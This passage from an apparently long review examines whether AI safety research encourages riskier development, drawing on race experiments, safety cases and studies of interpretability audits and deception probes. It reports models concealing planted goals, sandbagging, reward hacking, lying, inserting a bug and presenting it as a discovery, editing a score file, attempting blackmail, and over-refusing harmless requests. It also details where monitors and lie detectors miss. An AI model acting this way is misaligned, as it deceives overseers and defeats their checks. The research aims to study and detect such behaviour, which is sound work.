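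How drivers respond also depends on the kind of protection. The Formula One drivers responded more strongly when a crash became less likely to kill them than to safety changes in general. Chirinko and Harper add that repair costs and drivers' perceptions influence the response. An airbag does not lower repair costs, so a driver who no longer fears injury still has a reason to avoid a crash. Drivers also cannot respond to a safety feature they have not noticed.

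*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied all American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths. This shows that drivers take more risk when accidents cost them less. It is not risk compensation in the strict sense, because insurance doesn't make cars safer.

On most of these points, AI developers look more like racing drivers than commuters. They compete for large rewards, and they know about their own safety improvements because they commission and read the tests. The comparison is much weaker on who gets hurt, because a racing driver's mistake may injure the driver, whereas a developer that misjudges a model may mostly harm people outside the company.

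As in the formal models, a developer that cares little about outsiders is less cautious to begin with, so better safety research can reduce its caution less. But when such a developer takes more risk, most of the harm falls on other people, as it did on pedestrians in Peltzman's account and on spectators at NASCAR races. The traffic studies cannot show which effect is larger for AI companies.

These studies also depend on frequent accidents. Thousands of people die on the roads every year, so researchers could eventually find out whether seat belts saved lives. They could not use the same method to find out whether a detection method had lowered the chance of a rare disaster.

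### An AI race played for small sums

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to act as competing technology companies. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played against one other person, and in every round both chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

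A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

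Winners, but not losers, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a stated maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

If people compensate for risk, they should choose unsafe more often when the stated maximum is lower. The table shows how often they chose unsafe from the second round on. The last column is that share multiplied by the maximum, which is the risk a winner would face if they chose unsafe at the group's average rate.

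| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Risk for an average player who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. They added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its members did choose unsafe more often, by about 8 percentage points. (One figure caption in the paper states the reverse, but the group averages and the regressions agree on the direction.)

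It is uncertain whether the lower risk caused this. The gap is statistically significant in tests that treat every participant as independent, but not in regressions that account for the two players in a pair influencing each other. The experimenters also recruited the 10% group later, starting in November 2024 after they had finished recruiting the others, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Nationality did not significantly predict unsafe choices, but participants recruited months apart may differ in unmeasured ways.

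Even if the whole gap is real, the compensation was small. If the 10% group had played like the 60% group, an average player who won would have faced a risk of 5.6% instead of 6.4%. The extra unsafe choices offset only about 3% of the reduction from the 60% group's risk of 33.5%.

The rules of the race help explain why the stated risk mattered so little. If two players choose safe in every round of a nine-round race, except that one chooses unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize instead of half. Even in the 90% group, that single unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Because a small lead wins so much, changing the maximum risk does little to make the safe choice more attractive.

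In one regression, the odds that a participant chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This association is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). It also depends on what the players chose in the previous round. In a simpler analysis that ignores those choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan any of these analyses in advance,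 and they warn against interpreting the associations as causal.

People also react to their opponents, so a laboratory that relaxes its rules after a good safety result may be responding to a rival rather than to the result.

The experiment is a limited test of how companies behave. Participants could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee, and a setback hurt only the winner. Each person also saw only one level of risk, so the experiment did not test the situation that critics of interpretability describe, in which someone starts cautiously, learns that the technology has become safer, and then has to decide whether to speed up.

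### When a safety document becomes the justification

An alignment audit mostly changes what people believe about a danger, whereas seat belts and softer track walls directly reduce the harm from an accident. The closest precedent for an audit in older industries is therefore the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching hot pipes, which a careful analysis would have caught.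 He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

The Nimrod case supports only part of the critics' argument. It shows that a formal safety document can reassure people about a danger its authors overlooked. The harm came from a missed chance to find the fault. The case does not show that the document led the air force to fly more dangerously or drop a precaution, since the aircraft was already in service and people already trusted it.

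Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format itself invites confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. Leveson recommended that analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe. An interpretability team following her approach would report that its tools had found no hidden goals and also search for goals the tools might miss.

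Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias exists but think a better process can control it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed that writers look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one.

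This answers much of Leveson's objection, because readers can check which doubts the authors considered. It helps less with doubts the authors didn't think of or were reluctant to pursue. A team whose company is waiting to release a model has a reason to stop searching early, so the proposal works better if people outside the team also look for defeaters and can delay the release when they find one.

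## Experiments on what interpretability detects and misses

An audit that finds no flaws should reassure a developer only to the extent that it would have caught a flaw if there had been one. Researchers can't measure how often audits catch flaws directly on released models, because nobody knows which of them have serious hidden flaws. Instead, they train a model to have an unwanted goal or habit, then count how often auditors or an automatic detector find it.

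### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it, and then had four teams investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams found it. A team that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model queries failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

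That comparison changes access to the weights and access to the training data at the same time. A team with the weights can use interpretability, but a team with the training data can also search it for signs of the objective without examining activations. Only one team had the lower level of access, so its failure may also reflect its skill or luck. The game is good evidence that auditors do better with deep access to a model, but much weaker evidence about how much interpretability helped.

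*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest with stricter rules. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared a set of models, some of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is evidence against relying on a model's outputs alone, but it does not show that examining the models' internals would have worked.

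### Fifty-six planted flaws

AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor instead of a human team, so experimenters can repeat an audit as often as they like, changing only the tools. Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One copy flatters every user, one invents citations about AI safety, and one quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers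 ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor has begun | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

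With the three successful tools, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat. Honesty steering changes the model's activations by adding a direction that researchers associate with honest answers. It made the audits worse, partly because steered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

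Other white-box tools did better on easy targets. When the experimenters planted the behaviour using documents that described it and used the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they used example conversations instead of documents, the tools made almost no difference. On models trained more strongly against confessing, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Those models are probably the better guide to a flaw that a model conceals, although nobody knows which kind of planted flaw most resembles a real one.

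One of the five tools was a sparse autoencoder, which for several years was among the most popular methods in interpretability. It addresses a basic difficulty, which is that a single number in an activation rarely stands for a single concept. Researchers train a small network to rewrite each activation *h* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

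with nearly all the weights *f* equal to zero on any given text. Each direction *d* is called a feature. People, or another AI model, then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "criticism of government". An auditor can read off the labels of the active features and look for something that does not belong.

In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they helped in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about AI governance. Other tools worked better. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, and in 15 of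 16 with each of two black-box tools.

The agent also failed to use evidence it had. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out a feature about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. A stronger auditor might well have seen the connection, so these figures depend on both the tool and the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve.

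Another limitation of AuditBench is that every model has a planted flaw and the agent has instructions to find it. The benchmark therefore cannot measure two things a developer needs to know: how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model, and how often an auditor who was unsure whether a flaw existed would stop looking too soon.

### Probes and unfamiliar lies

Probe studies do measure false alarms. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, and on role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that the probes did well in several settings, but that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that such probes were not yet robust.

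They reported a detection rate of at least 96% with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, which means the probe missed about 27% of lies rather than at most 4%. The original underestimate of misses came from the threshold code, not from the underlying method.

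Most probe studies report a metric called AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open-weight models using one kind of lie. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the model, instructed to deceive, gives the wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, the number of examples it learned from and the probe's size.

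Access to the model's internals clearly helped detect familiar lies. A probe given only the text of the replies scored between 0.78 and 0.91 across models. Adding activations from the layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added almost nothing. A probe with that one layer scored 0.92 with 100 examples, while a probe without any internal layer scored only 0.90 with 3,000. With full access and all the data, the average score was 0.99.

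The same probes averaged 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In one kind, a model under pressure from a harmful request picks a different answer than it normally would, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing (0.49 and 0.47). Access to internals slightly lowered the scores on that kind of lie, and more training examples tended to lower the scores on unfamiliar lies in general. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learn details specific to their training examples. These may include traces of the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies without being told to.

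The study also included a task in which internals mattered more. A developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible, and the auditor tries to detect the swap. Auditors who saw only the small classifier's final prediction scored 0.50 however much data they had, because the prediction gave no information about the swap. Seeing the raw number behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. White-box access may therefore be most useful where the output cannot contain the answer, such as when checking a developer's honesty.

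Broader training fixes some of the failures on unfamiliar lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean tests became fragile when conditions changed. Probes trained on text in varied styles, though, scored about 0.98 on styles they had never seen. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is less optimistic about a general detector. It reports that existing probes raise false alarms on honest answers and react to irrelevant features of the text. A single universal probe improved the score by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108, but an auditor would need to know which type to look for. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from that work, their typical result fell slightly. A new writing style seems to be a much smaller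 change for a probe than a new reason for lying.

### Models that learned to lie in training

Most of these tests use models that lie because their instructions say so. Safety researchers worry about a different case, in which a model acquires a hidden aim during training and lies to protect it. A fair test of this is hard to build. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it without believing anything about the sky's color, and neither is a lie. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Earlier successes and failures of lie detectors on such models are therefore hard to interpret.

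The researchers built 13 new models whose beliefs they could check. Models in one group act on the belief that the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. To test whether the belief was real, the researchers had these models translate sentences into languages whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across this and other unfamiliar tasks, the better version acted on the planted belief 78% of the time. Another model deliberately does badly at mathematics in English.

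They tested three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. The first was the 2025 deception probe. The second was a new probe applied to the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". The third uses no activations and relies on the pattern in how likely the model is to answer yes to each of 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5.

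| Detector | Lying on instruction | Lying learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The 2025 probe still tended to score the trained liars' lies higher than honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the experimenters had set its alarm threshold on ordinary conversations, and at that threshold its classifications were close to worthless. A developer that uses a probe also has to set a threshold before it knows what the real lies look like, so the result at the preset threshold is closer to what it would experience.

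The best detector was another AI model that read the written reasoning of the models trained to lie, which is not interpretability in the strict sense. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the experimenters had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will help as one tool among many, which is plausible given the signal that remains in the newer probe. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Safety cases would need claims of this kind, but Cooney and colleagues think current methods are far from supporting them.

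A more encouraging result was that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This matters because risk compensation is most dangerous when developers wrongly expect a method to keep working on the next system. However, the trend was shown only for lying on instruction, and the test of learned lying used just two closely related models of the same size.

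### Reading words that a model does not write

A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words instead. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. The paper's results are the best recent evidence for the optimists.

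For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation *h*ₗ would shift the final activations, from which the model produces its words. They average this effect over many positions in a thousand texts, which yields a matrix *J*ₗ. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own last step:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)).

Here *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, norm rescales the activation, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words often name something the model is working with but has not written. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.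 Such interventions are important because a probe can pick up information that a model contains but does not use.

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to material from audits of the company's models. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the bug, before any word about deception appeared in its text. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, while the lens showed "manipulation". An auditor who read the transcripts closely could have caught both from the model's actions. The lens helped mainly by showing where to look and suggesting that these were not innocent mistakes.

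A harder test used a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, where the model's output looked unremarkable, its internal words included "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that an unmodified model showed no such words. Critics of interpretability most need to answer this result, because the lens revealed a planted disposition that the model was not displaying in its behaviour.

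Models may behave differently when they recognise that someone is observing them, and the lens offers a partial check on this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials (7%) and still refused on ethical grounds in most of the others. In this case interpretability reduced the reassurance from a clean behavioural test, which is the opposite of what the safetywashing argument predicts.

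The lens can also help prevent misbehaviour. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in tasks without an interruption. On a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the related internal patterns, the score rose to 0.22.

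These demonstrations do not establish how often the lens misses a flaw. In the audit examples, the researchers already had a suspicious transcript or a model with a known problem. According to the paper, some misaligned behaviour may bypass the part of the network that the lens reads, particularly if it is so well practised that it has become automatic. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers cannot interpret some of its output.

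The words that the lens shows also need interpretation. It showed "fake" when Opus 4.6 was fabricating a bug, but also when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that someone had given it fabricated search results. Charbel-Raphaël, who wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders in a later review of the essay. A feature for lying may mean that the model knows about lies, is able to lie, or is lying now, and only the last is cause for alarm.

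### Planted and natural flaws

All detection rates in these experiments come from planted flaws, and a flaw that arises on its own during training could be easier or harder to find.

Natural flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model further on one narrow subject, which changes a small part of its internal representations in ways that are easy to read. A tendency that emerges gradually over all of training may be spread more widely. Auditors in an experiment also know that there is a flaw to find, and it is one that somebody had thought of. Charbel-Raphaël's review adds a problem specific to sparse autoencoders. If a model misbehaves only in response to a certain trigger, researchers who build the dictionary from texts without that trigger should not expect it to contain a feature for the misbehaviour. He was nevertheless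 surprised by how well simple probes caught models with planted triggers, and wanted to know whether this would also hold for models that nobody had trained to be harmful.

In other ways, natural flaws may be easier to detect than planted ones. The hardest test models were specifically trained not to admit their behaviour. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident may lack that training, so it may show the habit in ordinary conversation or mention it when asked. A planted behaviour may also be just a reflex, as Cooney and colleagues found with earlier test models, whereas a model that schemes over many steps probably has to represent its goal somewhere, and a detector could find that representation.

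The choice of test also affects how white-box methods compare with black-box methods. Companies work much harder on how a commercial model comes across than researchers do on a test model. A commercial model's outputs may therefore reveal less about its flaws, and examining its internals may be relatively more useful than AuditBench suggests. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to develop white-box tools, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is.

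### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who did much to popularise interpretability, used to think that it was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI. This view is appealing because a sufficiently capable deceptive system could give whatever answers its evaluators want to hear, but faking the computation behind those answers would be much harder. On this reasoning, evaluators who want certainty must examine the computation itself.

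Nanda now rejects this conclusion. He agrees that outputs are an unreliable guide, but he thinks the argument holds interpretability to a lower standard. Networks store many more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. It is also much harder to prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism than to find one, because a researcher who finds none may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to rule it out. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could reach 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. The 2026 studies fit that expectation, since the same probes averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones.

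He recommends combining many imperfect methods rather than giving up on interpretability, which he values as a source of evidence whose errors differ from those of the other methods. He is unsure of his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI systems may one day do interpretability research.

One reply is that evaluators do not need a complete inventory of a model's mechanisms, because they can judge whether models are getting safer by tracking whether deception becomes more or less common from one generation to the next. But this also requires a detector that works equally well on each generation. Otherwise, a drop in detected deception could mean that the detector is missing more of it.

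Richard Ngo defended the field on different grounds in his response to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that scientific breakthroughs, such as those in electricity, open up uses that nobody could have described beforehand. He regards interpretability as the clearest route to a principled understanding of neural networks, which he thinks is necessary for making AI safe by design. Ngo may be right about the long run, and his argument supports funding the research, but it gives developers no reason to put more trust in a current interpretability test that finds no problems.

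### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean result should lower a developer's estimate of risk. Let *p* be the probability of a serious flaw before the audit, *d* the share of flawed models that the audit catches, and *f* the share of sound models on which it raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a flaw is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

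Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and that an audit catches 80% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Then 20 flawed models and 855 of the 900 sound ones pass. A model that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being flawed, or 2.3%, which is lower than the initial 10% by a factor of 4.4.

Now suppose that the 80% figure comes from tests on planted flaws, that these represent only half the ways a model can fail, and that the audit finds none of the others. It then catches 40% of flawed models overall, and 60 pass. The probability that a model is flawed after a clean result is 60 in 915, or 6.6%, so the audit actually reduces the probability by a factor of only 1.5.

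A developer that believes the first figure might conclude that it can deploy the model 4.4 times as widely without raising expected harm. If the second figure is correct, that expansion would raise expected harm to about 2.9 times what it would have been with no audit and the original limit. The developer could have expanded deployment by only about 50% without raising expected harm. The audit report would look the same in both cases, because a clean result gives no information about flaws the method cannot detect.

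Detection rates matter much more than false alarms to the reliability of a clean result. If the first audit raised false alarms on 20% of sound models instead of 5%, the probability that a model with a clean result is unsound would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7%. False alarms can still do harm, because a developer that gets used to dismissing them may also dismiss a real alarm. In the original example, 45 of the 125 models that fail the audit are sound.

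The calculation is sensitive to the detection rate. If a whole audit had the probe's original detection rate of 96% with 1% false alarms, a clean result would lower a 10% risk to 0.4%. With the corrected rate of 73.2%, the risk would be 2.9%. Both figures are too low for unfamiliar lies. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 flags sound and flawed cases equally often, so *d* equals *f* and a clean result does not change the risk. These rates also apply to single replies, not whole models. An auditor can examine thousands of replies, which helps against occasional misses but not against a kind of lie that the probe never recognises.

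A second method can help a great deal or hardly at all. The table continues the illustrative example. In each of the last two rows, the second method also catches 80% of the flaws it covers and has a 5% false alarm rate, independently of the first.

| Audit | Flawed models caught | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One method, covers all flaws | 80% | 2.3% |
| One method, covers half | 40% | 6.6% |
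| Two methods, both cover the same half | 48% | 6.0% |
| Two methods, each covers a different half | 80% | 2.4% |

Nanda's recommendation to combine methods therefore depends on whether interpretability finds flaws that other methods miss. AuditBench provides some evidence that methods can complement each other in this way. Petri, a black-box tool that runs many test conversations, helped the agent find models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. On models that withhold information to protect animals, ordinary chat did better, with 60 successes to Petri's 37.

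There is less evidence that white-box tools fill such gaps. Sparse autoencoders sometimes exposed the hidden opposition to AI regulation, but black-box tools did so more often. None of the white-box tools helped with the models that praise only Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behavior in 29 of 32 audits of the more easily audited versions by having the models write the user's next message. AuditBench did not include the Jacobian lens. If the lens can find sabotage in models whose outputs look normal, it may catch flaws that questioning misses, but establishing that would require a trial in which auditors examine sound and flawed models without knowing which is which.

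## Measurements of how far safety gains and capability gains overlap

Outsiders can test part of the capability claim (that safety work itself makes models more capable) by running safety and capability tests on many models, which doesn't require knowing how companies make decisions. If the models with the best safety scores are just the most capable ones, a developer can train a larger model and present its better safety scores as safety progress. This is safetywashing in the narrower academic sense. The 2024 paper that gave the word this meaning also measured how many safety tests allow it.

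### One capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Base models only continue a text, while chat models are trained further to follow instructions.

They arranged the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

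*C*ᵢ = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂.

Among chat models, this single number accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 tests.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark above that level tracks general capability about as closely as another capability test would. They count correlations below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

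| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
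| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. The amount of computing power used in training gave a similar picture.

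A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability because it is really measuring capability, or because the safety property it measures improves as models become more capable. In the second case, users do get a more truthful model, but ordinary scaling would have produced it anyway, so safety research deserves little of the credit. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that scaling will not fix. Some of these problems show up as negative correlations, although the one for weapons knowledge was almost inevitable, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

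The measured overlap between safety and capability sometimes depends entirely on the scoring rule. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. One common measure of this, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 on a test of general knowledge, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. They differ because the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. This second term shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if its calibration stays the same.

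Ren and colleagues also give an example of a developer using such a benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a set of ambiguous questions and a companion set whose text contains the answers. Its creators meant the companion set only as a comparison, and scores on that set have a 0.77 correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety metric. This supports the image claim but does not show intent to mislead.

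### What later studies changed

The 2024 sample contained models such as Llama-3 70B, which later models have far surpassed. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Their results partly confirm the 2024 findings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety property, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

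Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests was only weakly related to its reasoning or knowledge.

Ren and colleagues found that bias benchmarks were generally distinct from capability, but Desai and colleagues later found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may simply reason badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

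Desai and colleagues also found that how a test is scored affects the rankings. Tests graded by another AI model tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were meant to measure. Many capability and safety tests use multiple-choice questions, so this shared format may explain part of the 2024 correlations. It is unlikely to explain all of them, since MT-Bench uses an AI model as its grader and still correlated with capability at 0.79.

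The link is weaker for AI agents, which act through software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. The differences between the smaller and larger samples could be due to chance.

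Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on which company made them. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use dangerous tools, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models compared and among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored much better on safety than most models with higher quality ratings.

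Small samples of models can mislead in this kind of work. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores: how often a model recognised harmless behaviour by agents as harmless, and how little of a harmful task it carried out itself. This apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

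These studies suggest that safetywashing is easier with tests of what a model knows than with tests of what it does. They cannot settle the margin claim, because a correlation between scores does not show whether a developer relied on a better safety score, such as one on TruthfulQA, when it decided to release a larger model. The studies also compare finished models, so they do not show whether any particular safety technique made a model more capable.

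### How the effort needed for safety grows

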